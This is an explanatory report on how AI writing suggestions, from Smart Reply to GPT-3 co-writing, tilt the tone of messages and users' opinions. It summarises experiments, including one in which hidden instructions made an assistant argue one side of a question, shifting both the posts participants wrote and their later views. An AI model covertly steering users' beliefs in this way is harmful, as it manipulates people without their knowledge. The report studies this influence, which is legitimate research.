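# Do AI-suggested responses shift what users say, decide and believe?

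## How suggestions are made, and what it means for them to influence someone

A writing assistant is any tool that suggests words for a text someone is writing, such as the next word on a phone keyboard, a one-tap reply to an e-mail, the rest of a sentence, or a whole letter. The person can accept, edit or ignore the suggestion. Researchers study whether these suggestions change what people write, what they decide and what they believe afterwards.

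Many people now write with such help. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that by March, 32% of American workers had used AI on the job to write communications, documentation or instructions. YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* found that 17% of adults used AI to write at least weekly in 2026, up from 12% in August 2025, while 51% never did. Most people who write with AI don't have it write the whole text. In an April poll, YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), 22% of them said they had used it for entire texts that they then edited and sent, and 14% had sent such texts unedited. These figures probably understate how many people encounter suggestions, since someone who taps a ready-made "Thanks!" under an e-mail may not think of that as using AI.

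### Four forms, from a word to a letter

The shortest suggestions are single words. A phone keyboard shows a few likely next words above the keys, and the user taps one to insert it. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) reports that designers of early text-entry systems typically limited suggestions to one to three words, because longer ones take time to read and select.

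A suggested reply is a short, complete answer that the user can send with one tap. In an example from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), Gmail might display "Sounds good!", "See you then!" and "Tuesday works for me!" under an e-mail proposing a meeting time. Google built this feature, Smart Reply, after its engineers looked at several million e-mails with their replies and found that about a quarter of the replies were 20 tokens (words or punctuation marks) or shorter. By 2016, the feature was assisting with 10% of all replies that people sent from the mobile version of Google's Inbox app (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016, *Smart Reply*).

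An inline completion, such as Gmail's Smart Compose, appears at the cursor and continues the writer's text. Bhat and colleagues describe this as the most common way for AI suggestions to enter people's writing today. The last form is the AI draft, a whole message or paragraph that a model writes for the user to edit and send. In January 2026 Google announced in *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* that its drafting tool, Help Me Write, would be free to everyone, along with a new version of Smart Reply that imitates the user's style. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail*, both features are still limited to the United States for personal accounts without a paid plan.

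A longer suggestion determines more of what the user writes. A suggested next word determines a bit of phrasing, a suggested reply can determine whether the answer is yes, and a draft also determines which reasons to give and in what order. Length also changes the writer's task. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), a paper on mobile e-mail, recounts a comparison by Fu and colleagues in which users who got whole-message suggestions became editors and finished faster, while those who got one sentence at a time kept a stronger sense of agency and wrote more original content.

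### From the model to the screen

Every suggestion starts as a calculation of probability. A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. Google trained the model behind Smart Reply on real e-mails and the answers people had sent to them, so its probabilities follow past habits. To score a whole reply, the program multiplies the probabilities of its words, working out each one from the incoming message and the words already in place:

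P(reply | message) = P(word 1 | message) × P(word 2 | message, word 1) × …

Each factor is at most one, so an extra word can only lower the product. Short stock phrases therefore tend to score well.

Several steps besides scoring determine what the user sees. Smart Reply first runs a small model that estimates whether the incoming mail is likely to get an answer from a phone. About 11% of mails pass, and the rest get no suggestions. The main model then searches a fixed set of candidate replies. Kannan and colleagues assembled the set from sentences that many users had written, and aimed to keep out bad spelling ("your the best!"), misplaced intimacy ("thanks hon!") and hostility ("Leave me alone"). The program next marks down replies that would fit almost any message, groups candidates by meaning so that "I'll be there" and "Yes, I'll be there" are not both shown, and displays three. A later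 version, described in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017), typically narrows about 100 high-scoring candidates to three in much the same way.

Smart Compose has far less time. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Gmail Smart Compose*, aimed to answer 90% of requests within 60 milliseconds, with a new request at each keystroke. The model uses the subject line, the previous e-mail, the date, the user's locale and the words typed so far. It extends a few promising continuations one word at a time, dropping the weaker ones as it goes, and adjusts the final scores for length. The user sees only the best continuation, and only when its score passes a threshold that the engineers set according to how often they want suggestions to appear.

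Developers also filter out suggestions for reasons other than probability. When Chen and colleagues typed that they were meeting an investor next week, the model suggested "Did you want to meet him", but it suggested "her" when they typed "nurse" instead. They then removed every suggestion that contained a gendered pronoun.

Personalisation pulls the other way, towards the individual. Chen and colleagues trained a small model on each user's own sent mail and blended it with the general one:

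P(final) = α × P(personal) + (1 − α) × P(global)

α ranges from 0, where everyone gets the same model, to 1, where suggestions come only from the user's own past mail. Predictions were best at α = 0.4, and after launch users clicked on suggestions about 6% more often, in relative terms. The 2026 version of Gmail goes further. In *Google takes first steps toward an AI product that can actually tackle*, Munis (2026) quotes a Google executive as saying that the AI analyses a user's past e-mails for style, greetings, sign-offs and "what's going on in your life".

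In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023), the writing assistant suggests a completion about a second and a half after the writer pauses. The writer can accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for another, or keep typing. Researchers can log each of these responses, but companies rarely report them in detail. According to Munis, Google told journalists that 70% of business users of Help Me Write had taken its suggestion, but that figure counts people rather than messages and doesn't measure how much they edited.

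### How an accurate model can produce a lean

An assistant has a lean when it offers one view, tone or style more often than the alternatives. It can have a lean even if its predictions are accurate and its training data is not slanted, as an invented example shows. Suppose a colleague asks, "Can you take my shift on Saturday?", and that 60% of past replies to such messages were friendly and 40% were not, with the following wordings.

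| Reply (invented) | Share of past replies | Tone | On screen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure, happy to!" | 25% | friendly | yes |
| "Of course!" | 20% | friendly | yes |
| "No problem!" | 15% | friendly | yes |
| "No." | 12% | not friendly | no |
| "I can't." | 11% | not friendly | no |
| "Ask someone else." | 9% | not friendly | no |
| "Why me?" | 8% | not friendly | no |

The model has learned these shares exactly. The product displays the three most probable replies, all of which are friendly, so friendly replies make up 100% of the suggestions but only 60% of past replies. If half the users tap a suggestion, regardless of what they would have written, and the other half type their own replies in the old proportions, 80% of the replies sent will be friendly (half of 100% plus half of 60%). The colleague asking the favour will receive friendlier replies on average, even though users' feelings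 haven't changed.

The result depends on both the totals and how people divide their replies among wordings. If everyone who gave an unfriendly reply had written "No.", that wording would have made up 40% of replies and come top of the list.

Kannan and colleagues describe a similar case at Google. Of their model's ten highest-scoring replies to "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", nine were acceptances in slightly different words and the tenth was "What time?" The engineers thought that positive replies might be more common in e-mail, and that people may decline less directly, which would spread refusals across many low-scoring sentences. Grouping replies by meaning removes repeated acceptances but doesn't add a refusal, so the engineers added a rule. If at least one of the top two replies is positive and none of the top three is negative, the program searches again among negative replies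 only and puts the best one in third place. Users asked to tomorrow's meeting then saw "Sure, I'll be there.", "Yes, I can." and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow."

Of all the suggestions people chose, 45% came from the first position, 35% from the second and 20% from the third. Because the program puts the likeliest reply first, these shares don't show how much a reply's position affected people's choices and how much the reply itself did. Even with the rule, two of the three replies to the meeting request accept, and later studies found a positivity bias in real products, meaning that their suggestions tend to be friendly or agreeable. Suggestions can also lean politically or culturally when the training text or the maker's choices favour some views over others.

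### Text, decision and attitude

A suggestion influences someone when they write, decide or believe something they would not have without it. Accepting a suggestion doesn't prove influence, because a person who was about to type "Thank you" and accepts "Thank you" from the screen has only saved a second. Chen and colleagues compared their models' suggestions with what people had written in their e-mails, which gives an idea of how often a suggestion might match what someone would have written anyway. One model's single-word suggestions matched the writer's own word 85% of the time, but its five-word suggestions matched exactly only 32% of the time. Many of the mismatches probably meant the same thing in other words, but longer suggestions leave more room for a difference.

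Influence on text is the easiest to observe. Researchers have readers or a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) judge how friendly the finished messages are, or which side of a question they take. The view a text conveys is its expressed opinion. A decision is a choice with consequences outside the text, such as taking the shift. An attitude is the view a person reports when asked separately from the writing task.

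A suggestion can change what someone writes without changing what they decide. A worker who taps "Sure, happy to!" when asked to work on Saturday might otherwise have typed "ok" and still worked. A changed decision doesn't show a changed attitude either, since a worker may accept because refusing would have meant typing, and still think the request unfair. If an assistant has supplied half the sentences of an essay, a reader who rates the essay's opinion is partly rating the assistant's sentences, which the writer may have kept out of haste or indifference. Suggestions can also influence people who don't use them. Someone who rejects a suggested argument may still find it persuasive an hour later, and a log of accepted words would miss this.

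Asking writers whether an assistant influenced them is not enough to establish whether it did. Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 people just after they had written with an assistant whose suggestions favored one side, and found that the participants had not noticed its influence and felt in full control.

### How an experiment isolates the influence

Comparing people who use writing assistants with people who don't is little better, because the two groups already differ in other ways. The Census Bureau found that 34% of workers under 50 had used AI for writing at work, compared with 29% of older workers. If AI-assisted e-mails were more informal, that might be partly because their writers were younger.

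Random assignment removes this problem by letting chance decide who writes with the assistant and who joins the control group, which does the same task without the treatment. In a large enough sample the groups will be alike on average in age, mood and opinion, so any later difference beyond what chance would produce comes from the treatment. What the experiment measures depends on what the control group gets. Bhat and colleagues randomly assigned their interviewees to an assistant that was either positive or critical about social media. Comparing these two groups shows how much the assistants' effects differ, but measuring the effect of either one also requires a group that writes unaided.

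Many experiments measure participants' attitudes before the writing starts. Random assignment works without this baseline, but having one makes small changes easier to detect and shows whose views changed. But people who have just stated an opinion may stick to it to be consistent, or may guess what the study is about.

Because one study may use a seven-point scale and another a scale from 0 to 100, researchers often divide the difference between groups by the standard deviation, the usual spread of the answers:

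d = (average of treated group − average of control group) / standard deviation

Suppose the control group averages 4.0 on a seven-point scale, the assisted group averages 4.3, and the standard deviation (SD) is 1.5. The effect size, d, is then 0.3 / 1.5, or 0.2 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average assisted person scores higher than about 58% of the control group. Because d depends on how much answers vary within the sample, the same 0.3-point difference would give a larger d among people who mostly agree with one another.

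In a field experiment, where people go about their ordinary business, many of those who receive an assistant will never use it. The intent-to-treat effect is the average effect of being assigned to the treatment, including on people who never use it. If 1,000 people receive an assistant, 250 use it and shift by 0.4 standard deviations (SD), and the other 750 do not shift, the intent-to-treat effect is 0.1 SD. Dropping the 750 would give a larger estimate but lose the benefit of random assignment, because people who choose to use a tool may differ from those who don't.

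Laboratory studies often require participants to use AI suggestions, so they don't show how often people would choose to use them. Stanford HAI describes an experiment by the communication researcher Hannah Mieczkowski with 35 pairs of strangers, in half of which one partner had to write with Smart Reply. This design measures how suggestions affect a conversation when people use them. In Google's Inbox app, where suggestions were optional, nine in ten mobile replies were sent without one.

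## Suggested phrases and replies make messages more positive, 2016 to 2023

Google released Smart Reply in its Inbox app in November 2015. Before the release, its engineers found a positivity bias in a prototype, which suggested "I love you" in reply to almost any e-mail. Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015) attributes this to how often people write "Thanks", "Sounds good" and "I love you", which made such replies the safest guesses when the model couldn't tell what an e-mail called for. Google staff who tested the feature saw "I love you" suggested for work e-mails. Their feedback helped to remove it, according to Google's announcement for users, which is also titled *Computer, respond to this email*.

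The engineers corrected the scores for how common each reply is in general. In its simplest form, the correction is a division:

adjusted score = P(reply | message) / P(reply)

In a made-up example, "I love you" makes up 2% of all replies, and the model also gives it a 2% probability as a reply to an e-mail asking for a report. Its adjusted score is 1. "I'll send it today" makes up only 0.1% of all replies, but the model gives it a 1% probability for this e-mail, so its adjusted score is 10 and it ranks higher.

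This removes replies that fit any message, but it has little effect on "Yes, I can be there", which is specific to an invitation and keeps its high score. Kannan and colleagues still saw a strong tendency towards positive replies after the correction, so they added the rule that puts a refusal in third place when the leading replies accept.

The system applies that rule in addition to grouping replies by meaning. The engineers began with about 100 groups, such as thanks or apologies, and gave each one three to five examples. An algorithm added other frequent sentences with similar wording to these groups and proposed new groups for the rest. Human raters checked the results. When the engineers turned off all the measures for variety and showed the three top-scoring replies, users clicked on suggestions about 7.5% less often, in relative terms.

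The rule also works in reverse, adding an acceptance when every leading reply is a refusal. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* describes the same pair of rules in the 2017 version. But Kannan and colleagues count a reply as positive only if it is clearly affirmative, such as one starting with "Yes", "Sure" or "Of course", so warm replies that don't agree to anything, such as "Great news!", may not trigger the rule.

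In 2018 Hohenstein and Jung classified the suggested replies in Allo, a Google messaging app, and found that 43.8% were positive and 3.95% negative. Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues cite these figures in *I Can't Reply with That* (2021) and note that some of the positive lean may come from language itself, since people use positive words more often, and in greater variety, than negative ones. They also interviewed 15 employees of a large technology company, who described overly positive replies as a problem. One of them explained that people don't usually say no without giving a reason, because a bare refusal can look cold. This fits the Google engineers' guess that people decline indirectly. It also means that short suggested replies suit acceptances better than refusals.

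Users may like friendly suggestions. Robertson and colleagues examined click logs from Microsoft's Outlook and found that people tended to choose short, positive and polite replies. The researchers didn't control which replies appeared, so they couldn't tell how much of this was preference and how much came from what Outlook showed.

### Restaurant reviews, 2018

If a model favours positive phrases because its training text does, balancing that text might correct it. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos tried this with restaurant reviews in *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing* (2018). Online reviews are mostly favourable. The average rating was 3.6 stars out of five in their collection of Yelp restaurant reviews, and 4.2 in a collection of 82 million Amazon reviews. They therefore trained a phrase predictor on equal numbers of Yelp reviews at each rating from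 one to five stars.

To test it, they simulated retyping reviews that the model had not seen. At a chosen point in each review, they paired one of the three phrases that the program would have suggested with the five words that the reviewer had actually written. Three crowdworkers judged which was more positive, or answered "neither", and the majority decided.

The balanced model's suggestions still tended to be more positive than the original text. At the beginning of a sentence, the judges rated the suggested phrase more positive in 164 of 263 cases, or 62%. The gap was smaller in the middle of a sentence, where the suggestion was rated more positive in 112 of the 184 comparisons in which one text was judged more positive. When Arnold and colleagues repeated the test with single words, they found no clear tendency either way. Single words like "the" or "food" often lack the positive or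 negative judgement that a phrase can express.

The difference between mid-sentence and start-of-sentence suggestions resembles the "I love you" problem. In mid-sentence, the model can use the words already written to predict what the writer means to say. At the start of a sentence, it has less context, so it suggests common phrases. Writers also tend to pause there to plan what comes next, so the suggestions are most skewed toward the positive when they are most likely to affect the plan.

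Arnold and colleagues were not sure why balancing had failed. Review length can't explain it, because one-star reviews averaged 147 words against 115 for five-star ones, so the balanced collection contained more text from unhappy customers. One-star reviews may still include phrases like "a friend recommended this to me", and some begin with praise before complaining. Wording may also play a part, as in the example of the Saturday shift, though the researchers did not test this. Diners may praise restaurants in stock phrases but complain about particular things, such as a hair in the soup or a lost booking.

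In a second study, they tested whether the tone of suggestions changes what people write. They recruited 38 people and had each list four places they had visited, two better than average and two worse. The participants reviewed all four on their own phones, using a keyboard that suggested words and phrases. The suggestions leaned positive for two of the reviews and negative for the other two.

Participants in a pilot study had ignored suggestions that seemed irrelevant, so the researchers couldn't simply insert praise or abuse. At each point, the program generated 400 candidate phrases by taking the 20 most likely phrases starting with each of the 20 most likely next words. A classifier estimated the probability that each phrase came from a five-star review or, in the negative version, a one-star review. The program started with the three most likely phrases and swapped in more positive (or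 more negative) ones. To keep the suggestions plausible, each replacement had to be at least 0.36 times as likely as the phrase it replaced.

Crowdworkers who didn't know which suggestions a writer had seen rated the positive content of every sentence from 0 to 2. Reviews averaged 1.22 with the positive suggestions and 0.98 with the negative ones, a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations. Arnold and colleagues found that switching from negative to positive suggestions changed a review's positive content by 77% as much as one extra star in the writer's own rating of the restaurant. The amount of negative content did not differ significantly.

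That asymmetry probably reflects the suggestions. An automatic measure of tone, on a scale from −1 to 1, gave the positive version an average of 0.23 and the negative version 0.07, so even the "negative" suggestions were slightly favourable. The positive version was not significantly more positive than the balanced model without any manipulation. In effect, the experiment compared a phrase predictor's usual positive bias with a weaker one, and the usual bias produced more praise. Nobody wrote without suggestions, so the experiment can't show the effect of either version on its own.

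The participants may also have guessed what the researchers were studying, since they had to list good and bad experiences and then rate the tone of the suggestions. To reduce this risk, Arnold and colleagues called the suggestions "shortcuts" and presented them as a way to type faster. Some writers noticed the influence anyway, and one said the predictions seemed to be guiding the writing. Overall, though, people commented more favourably on the positive version.

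### Photo captions, 2020

Single-word suggestions had shown no clear lean in tone, but they can change a text in other ways. *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020), by the same researchers, added the comparison with unaided writing that their earlier work lacked. In the study, 109 people each wrote 12 photo captions: four with three suggested words always displayed, four with suggestions shown only when the model's confidence was high, and four with no suggestions.

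The main measure was the number of predictable words in a caption. A word counted as predictable if it would have been among the three suggestions before the writer typed its first letter. This applied whether or not suggestions were on, so the researchers could use the same measure for all three conditions.

When suggestions were always visible, people used about one fewer unpredictable word per caption (5.6 instead of 6.7), and captions shrank from 14.6 words to 13.9. When low-confidence suggestions were hidden, as in Gmail's Smart Compose, people still used only 5.8 unpredictable words per caption, even though the threshold was set to hide about half of the suggestions.

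Arnold and colleagues propose two explanations. People may replace a specific word with a suggested one, writing "man" instead of "hitter" or "baseball player". They may also skip a word. Someone about to type "green tennis court" might tap the suggestion "tennis" and leave out "green". In 69% of the captions people wrote without suggestions, the program would have offered the word after next at least once. An exploratory analysis also suggested that captions had fewer adjectives, especially colours, when suggestions were always visible.

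Saving effort doesn't fully explain the shorter captions, because participants wrote the longest ones without suggestions, when they had to type every letter. They found the suggestions helpful, made fewer typing errors with them and reported less effort. The sample and the task were artificial, and the researchers warn against assuming that commercial keyboards have effects of the same kind and size.

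### Conversations between strangers, 2020 to 2023

In conversation, unlike in a review or a caption, a friendlier message can also change how the other person responds. In a small early experiment by Hannah Mieczkowski at Stanford, participants who had to use Smart Reply wrote more positively than those who had no suggestions, according to preliminary results that Stanford HAI reported in 2020.

*Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, DiFranzo and colleagues, 2021) reports two larger experiments in which people could use or ignore the suggestions. The journal version (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) corrects some of the analysis, and the results below are from that version unless stated otherwise.

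For the first experiment, they recruited 219 pairs of workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each pair had to agree by text chat on the three best changes Mechanical Turk could make to its handling of unfairly rejected work. A typical conversation lasted about seven minutes and 21 messages. They randomly assigned each person separately to see Google's suggested replies or not, so both, one or neither member of a pair could have them. Suggested replies made up 14.3% of the messages sent. People with access to them sent about 10% more messages per minute.

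The researchers wanted to know how a person's use of suggested replies affects their partner's opinion of them. Use was each person's own choice, but access to the suggestions was random, and nobody knew whether their partner had it or which messages came from a suggestion. If access affects a partner's ratings only through the suggested replies that a person goes on to send, then dividing the difference in ratings by the difference in use gives the effect of use:

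effect of use = (average rating with access − average rating without) / (share of suggested replies with access − share without)

As an invented example, suppose that suggested replies make up 20% of the messages from people with access to them and none of the messages from people without access. If partners rate the first group's cooperation at 33 points and the second group's at 30, the estimated effect of going from no suggested replies to only suggested replies is 3 / 0.2 = 15 points, or 1.5 points for every ten-percentage-point increase in their share of messages. Economists call random access used this way an instrumental variable. The estimate would be wrong if just seeing suggestions changed what people typed themselves, but the researchers found no significant sign of this in the tone of the typed messages.

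The real estimates were close to this example. When a person's share of suggested replies rose by ten percentage points, their partner rated them about 1.6 points higher on cooperation and about 2.2 points higher on affiliation, meaning warmth and closeness. These figures are imprecise. The reported statistics for cooperation are compatible with an increase of anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.9 points.

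By contrast, participants thought worse of partners they suspected of using suggested replies. After the conversation, Hohenstein and colleagues explained what suggested replies were and asked participants how often they thought their partner had used them. The more use participants suspected, the less cooperative and more domineering they found their partner, and the less close they felt to them. This held even after accounting for the partner's actual use.

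The two findings are compatible because people were poor at detecting suggested replies. Their guesses correlated with actual use at only 0.22, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. They read slightly warmer messages and rated the sender accordingly. Access to suggested replies was assigned at random but suspicion was not, so the experiment can't show whether suspicion itself damages a relationship. Someone whose partner seemed curt or evasive may have formed a low opinion first and then suspected that a machine was writing.

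People also wrote more positively when their partner used more suggested replies, even after the researchers excluded all suggested replies from the analysis. So a suggestion can change the wording of someone who never saw it. People with access to suggestions sounded more positive because of the replies they tapped. The messages they typed themselves were not significantly more positive than those of people without suggestions.

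### How positive were Google's replies?

In their second experiment, Hohenstein and colleagues varied the tone of the suggestions. They assigned 291 new pairs to see Google's replies, positive replies such as "I like it", negative replies such as "No you are not", or no suggestions. The program drew the positive and negative replies at random from a list, regardless of what the other person had written. An automatic tool then scored the tone of the conversations.

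Conversations with deliberately positive replies were 0.35 SD more positive than those with negative replies. Conversations with Google's replies were 0.32 SD more positive than those with negative replies, and did not differ significantly from those with deliberately positive replies.

Google's replies did not, however, make conversations significantly more positive than having no suggestions at all. The 2021 version, which counts 299 pairs, gives the figure of 0.35 for positive and Google replies against negative replies or none. The 2023 version gives the same figure for positive against negative replies only. The narrower, safer reading is that changing the tone of suggestions changes the tone of a conversation. This experiment doesn't establish that Google's product made people friendlier than they would have been unaided. The first experiment offers some support for that claim, since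 people with access to Google's replies sent slightly more positive messages, though the result only just reached statistical significance.

When the researchers removed the tapped replies from the second experiment's conversations, the differences between the groups almost disappeared, so the suggestions had changed the conversations mainly through the replies people tapped. This agrees with the first experiment's result for people who had suggestions, but it does not support the finding that the warmer tone spread to messages people typed themselves. That finding needs to be replicated before it is relied on heavily.

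Employees answering work e-mails showed a similar pattern. In *Who Wrote this?*, Wenker (2023) asked 346 people at two German companies to answer 12 e-mails based on a sales manager's real ones. One group saw suggested replies written by five employees. The other two groups saw AI-generated suggestions, and one of these groups had only a few seconds per e-mail. Everyone could also type their own answer. Tone is scored from −1 to 1.

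| Source of suggestions | Tone of suggestions | Tone of answers | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human colleagues | 0.36 | 0.47 | 92% |
| AI | 0.55 | 0.58 | 87% |
| AI, with a time limit | 0.55 | 0.64 | 83% |

Answers were more positive when the suggestions were more positive. So many people accepted a suggestion that the answers consisted largely of the suggestions themselves, and the human replies differed from the AI ones in quality as well as tone. There was again no group without suggestions. Unexpectedly, people under the time limit accepted fewer suggestions. When the replies didn't fit, for instance because an e-mail contained two questions, they gave up on them sooner and typed their own.

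All these experiments used invented tasks or simplified messages. Shay, Davidson and Grinberg (2024), in *EnronSR*, instead compared Google's suggestions with replies people had sent at work. They used the archive of Enron, an American energy company whose e-mails from 1998 to 2002 became public after a legal case. In May 2022 they set up 150 Gmail accounts to stand in for Enron employees, sent them a selection of the messages in their original order and recorded what Smart Reply suggested. They had both Google's suggestions and a human reply for 3,406 e-mails.

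A classifier labelled 81.2% of Google's suggestions positive. Human replies were negative twice as often as the suggestions. In one case an employee had written "I do not want my name in the article", while Smart Reply offered "Will do.", "Thanks, I'll take a look." and "Looks good to me." None of the three was a refusal, although Google's engineers had written their rule about refusals six years earlier. The 81.2% is not comparable with the 43.8% for Allo, because this classifier had no neutral category. Two other tools that score tone on a sliding scale gave similar results.

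The suggestions were also shorter, averaging about three words, while the first sentence of a human reply averaged ten. Smart Reply offered nothing for 64% of the e-mails that people had answered. Shay and colleagues scored how close each suggestion was to the human reply, where a score near 1 indicates nearly the same meaning. Even the closest of the three suggestions averaged only 0.25.

They then asked GPT-3, a general language model from OpenAI, to answer the same e-mails. Its replies were less often positive than Google's and closer to the human mix of tones. Their first sentences were almost as long as human ones, at 9.5 words, and they scored 0.31 for similarity in meaning to the human replies, which was higher than Google's score but still far from a match. Machine-written replies therefore don't always have a strong positivity bias. GPT-3 was a newer model, could write at any length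 and was not restricted to a list of safe replies, and the comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered. Drafts by 2025 models again had a markedly positive tone.

The Enron e-mails are old and come from one company. Shay and colleagues judged that 93% of the replies in a sample could have been written today. Gmail also adapts its suggestions to the user, so real employees with longer histories might have seen somewhat different suggestions.

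### Tone, decisions and beliefs

None of these studies measured whether suggestions changed a writer's attitude to a disputed question. Hohenstein and colleagues asked people what they thought of their partner, but not what they thought about rejected work before and after discussing it. They also analyzed the tone of the conversations but not the three changes each pair agreed on, so the study doesn't show whether suggested replies affected the decision.

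Wenker interprets the German employees' more positive answers as a loss of agency, meaning their capacity to decide and act. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on tone, because a person can say yes more warmly without changing their decision. The employees were also answering e-mails in a survey, so saying yes did not commit them to anything.

The restaurant study came closest to measuring opinions. Arnold and colleagues asked participants to rate each restaurant before and after reviewing it. Ratings rose by an average of 0.27 stars with positive suggestions and 0.10 stars with negative ones. The difference of 0.17 stars was not statistically significant, but with 38 writers the study could easily have missed a small effect. Participants had also visited the restaurants and already rated them, so their opinions may have been harder to shift than opinions on a public question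 they had hardly considered.

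## The first experiment on opinions, 2023

Maurice Jakesch, then a doctoral student at Cornell University, and four colleagues tested whether AI suggestions can shift opinions on a public question. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, they had 1,506 Americans write a short post on whether social media is good for society, either alone or with inline completions that favoured one side. The participants then answered a survey about their own views. In the Cornell announcement *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, Waldron (2023) calls this the first study to show that writing with an AI tool can sway a person's opinions.

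### The task and the two hidden instructions

The researchers took the question from ProCon.org, a website about controversial issues. They wanted a topic that mattered politically but wasn't so divisive that entrenched views would stifle debate. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online marketplace for paid research. Participants saw a page that looked like a Reddit discussion and had to reply in at least five sentences. The researchers randomly assigned 507 participants to the control group, 508 to an assistant whose completions favoured social media, and 491 to one whose completions criticised it.

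Both assistants ran on GPT-3. When a participant paused, the program sent the post so far to the model and displayed the continuation in grey, letter by letter, as if a co-writer were typing. If the participant didn't resume writing, the program kept adding text until it had suggested at least two sentences.

GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives, so the researchers could make it favor one side by adding text to its input, without retraining it. The program began the input with the discussion question and the instruction "Explain why social media is good for society", or the same instruction with "bad", followed by the post. It removed the added text before showing the result, so the participant never saw it.

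In early trials this worked until a participant argued firmly for the other side. The model's completions then matched the participant's view, because the most likely sentence after several complaints about social media is another complaint. The researchers therefore added a second instruction just before the participant's last sentence: "One sentence continuing the essay explaining why social media is good" (or "bad").

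Suppose that someone with the favourable assistant has written "Social media makes teenagers anxious. It also spreads lies." The model receives the question, the first instruction, the sentence about teenagers, the second instruction and finally the sentence about lies, which it has to continue. The second instruction describes an essay in praise of social media, and because it comes just before the sentence about lies, the model is more likely to mention a benefit next. The researchers also tried fine-tuning, or training the model further on selected examples, but the fine-tuned models didn't reliably favour one side.

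People rated a sample of the model's suggestions to check whether they favored the intended side. Of the whole sentences it suggested, 86% supported that side and 8% argued both sides. The lean was weaker when the participant had begun a sentence and the model only finished it, with 62% supporting the intended side and 19% arguing both.

### What people wrote

A separate group of 500 people labeled each sentence of the finished posts as arguing that social media is good for society, bad for society, both or neither. When more than one person labeled a sentence, their labels agreed 84% of the time. The table gives the results for the posts and the later survey, using the percentages in the charts of the published conference version.

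| | Critical assistant | No assistant | Favourable assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences arguing that social media is good | 18% | 28% | 45% |
| Sentences arguing that it is bad | 53% | 36% | 25% |
| People who said afterwards that it is good for society | 26% | 35% | 45% |
| People who said afterwards that it is not | 41% | 33% | 25% |

Jakesch and colleagues report that participants with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times more likely than the control group to argue that social media is good, and that those with the critical assistant were 2.0 times more likely to argue that it is bad. Waldron likewise writes that people were "twice as likely" to agree with their assistant. These figures come from a logistic regression, which compares odds, and odds exaggerate the change in percentages. The share of favourable sentences rose from 28% to 45%, a factor of 1.6, while the odds about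 doubled, from 0.39 (28 to 72) to 0.82 (45 to 55).

The researchers also scored each sentence as 1 for good, −1 for bad and 0 for anything else, and averaged the scores. Each assisted group's average differed from the control group's by about 0.29 points in the direction its assistant leaned. The standard deviation was 0.58, so the effect size was d = 0.5, somewhat larger than the d = 0.37 between the two kinds of restaurant review.

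The control group had no assistant, so comparing it with an assisted group mixes the effect of the assistant's lean with the effect of having any assistant. A third assistant with balanced suggestions would have separated the two. But the favourable and critical assistants differed only in the side they supported, and they moved the posts in opposite directions by similar amounts, which the presence of an assistant alone can't explain.

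Participants still wrote most of the words themselves. They wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion. Another 25% mixed their own words with the model's, typically a few typed words followed by the rest of a suggested sentence, and they accepted 11.5% whole. About a quarter of participants accepted no suggestions, while one in ten let the model write more than three-quarters of their post.

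### Were people just in a hurry?

Participants earned $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes on average. Those who wanted to finish quickly may have accepted suggested sentences without caring what they argued, in which case the posts would reflect the writers' haste more than their opinions.

To test whether haste explained the effect, the researchers compared quick and slow writers. Among people who spent less than 160 seconds on their post, the difference from the control group was 0.38 points, so haste added to the effect. Among those who took four to six minutes, it was still 0.20 points (d = 0.34). Typing five sentences takes less time than that, so these people had time to consider the suggestions they accepted.

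This mostly answers the objection, but people chose their own pace. Slow writers may have differed from quick ones in other ways, such as how much they cared about the subject or how well they typed.

Bhat and colleagues, including three of the original researchers, later reanalysed the keystroke logs of 1,291 of the sessions. Their results also count against haste as the main explanation. Participants with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, after roughly 250 seconds instead of 269, so using it to finish quickly gained them little. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 of those seconds. Based on the control group's pauses, the researchers calculated that suggestions would have been visible to its members for only 72 seconds. The difference, around 40 seconds per person, is a cautious estimate of the extra time people spent reading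 and weighing the suggestions.

The logs also provide some evidence on whether the lean affected anything beyond the accepted words, which the 2023 paper leaves open. In Hohenstein and colleagues' second chat experiment, the differences in tone almost disappeared once the researchers removed the tapped replies. Bhat and colleagues used a language model to sort the posts and suggestions into 20 topics. "Addiction and distraction" made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in the posts written with it. When at least one suggestion touched on a topic, the odds that the participant wrote about that topic were about four times higher, and they were still 1.65 times higher when only the words that people typed themselves were counted.

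Part of that relationship must come from participants' writing influencing the suggestions. The model continued the participant's own text, so a person who brought up bullying was more likely to receive a suggestion about bullying. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is not strictly causal. The analysis makes it plausible that suggestions changed what people typed themselves, but doesn't show how much.

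### What they believed afterwards

After the writing task, participants took a survey whose central question was "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" The researchers separated this question from the post so that participants would be less likely to connect the two.

In the control group, 35% said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of people who had written with the favourable assistant and 26% of those who had written with the critical one. The standardised effects were d = 0.22 and d = 0.19, and both include people who never accepted a suggestion.

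The shift in attitudes was therefore less than half as large as the shift in the posts. A judge who inferred the writers' beliefs from their posts would have overestimated how much the assistants had changed those beliefs.

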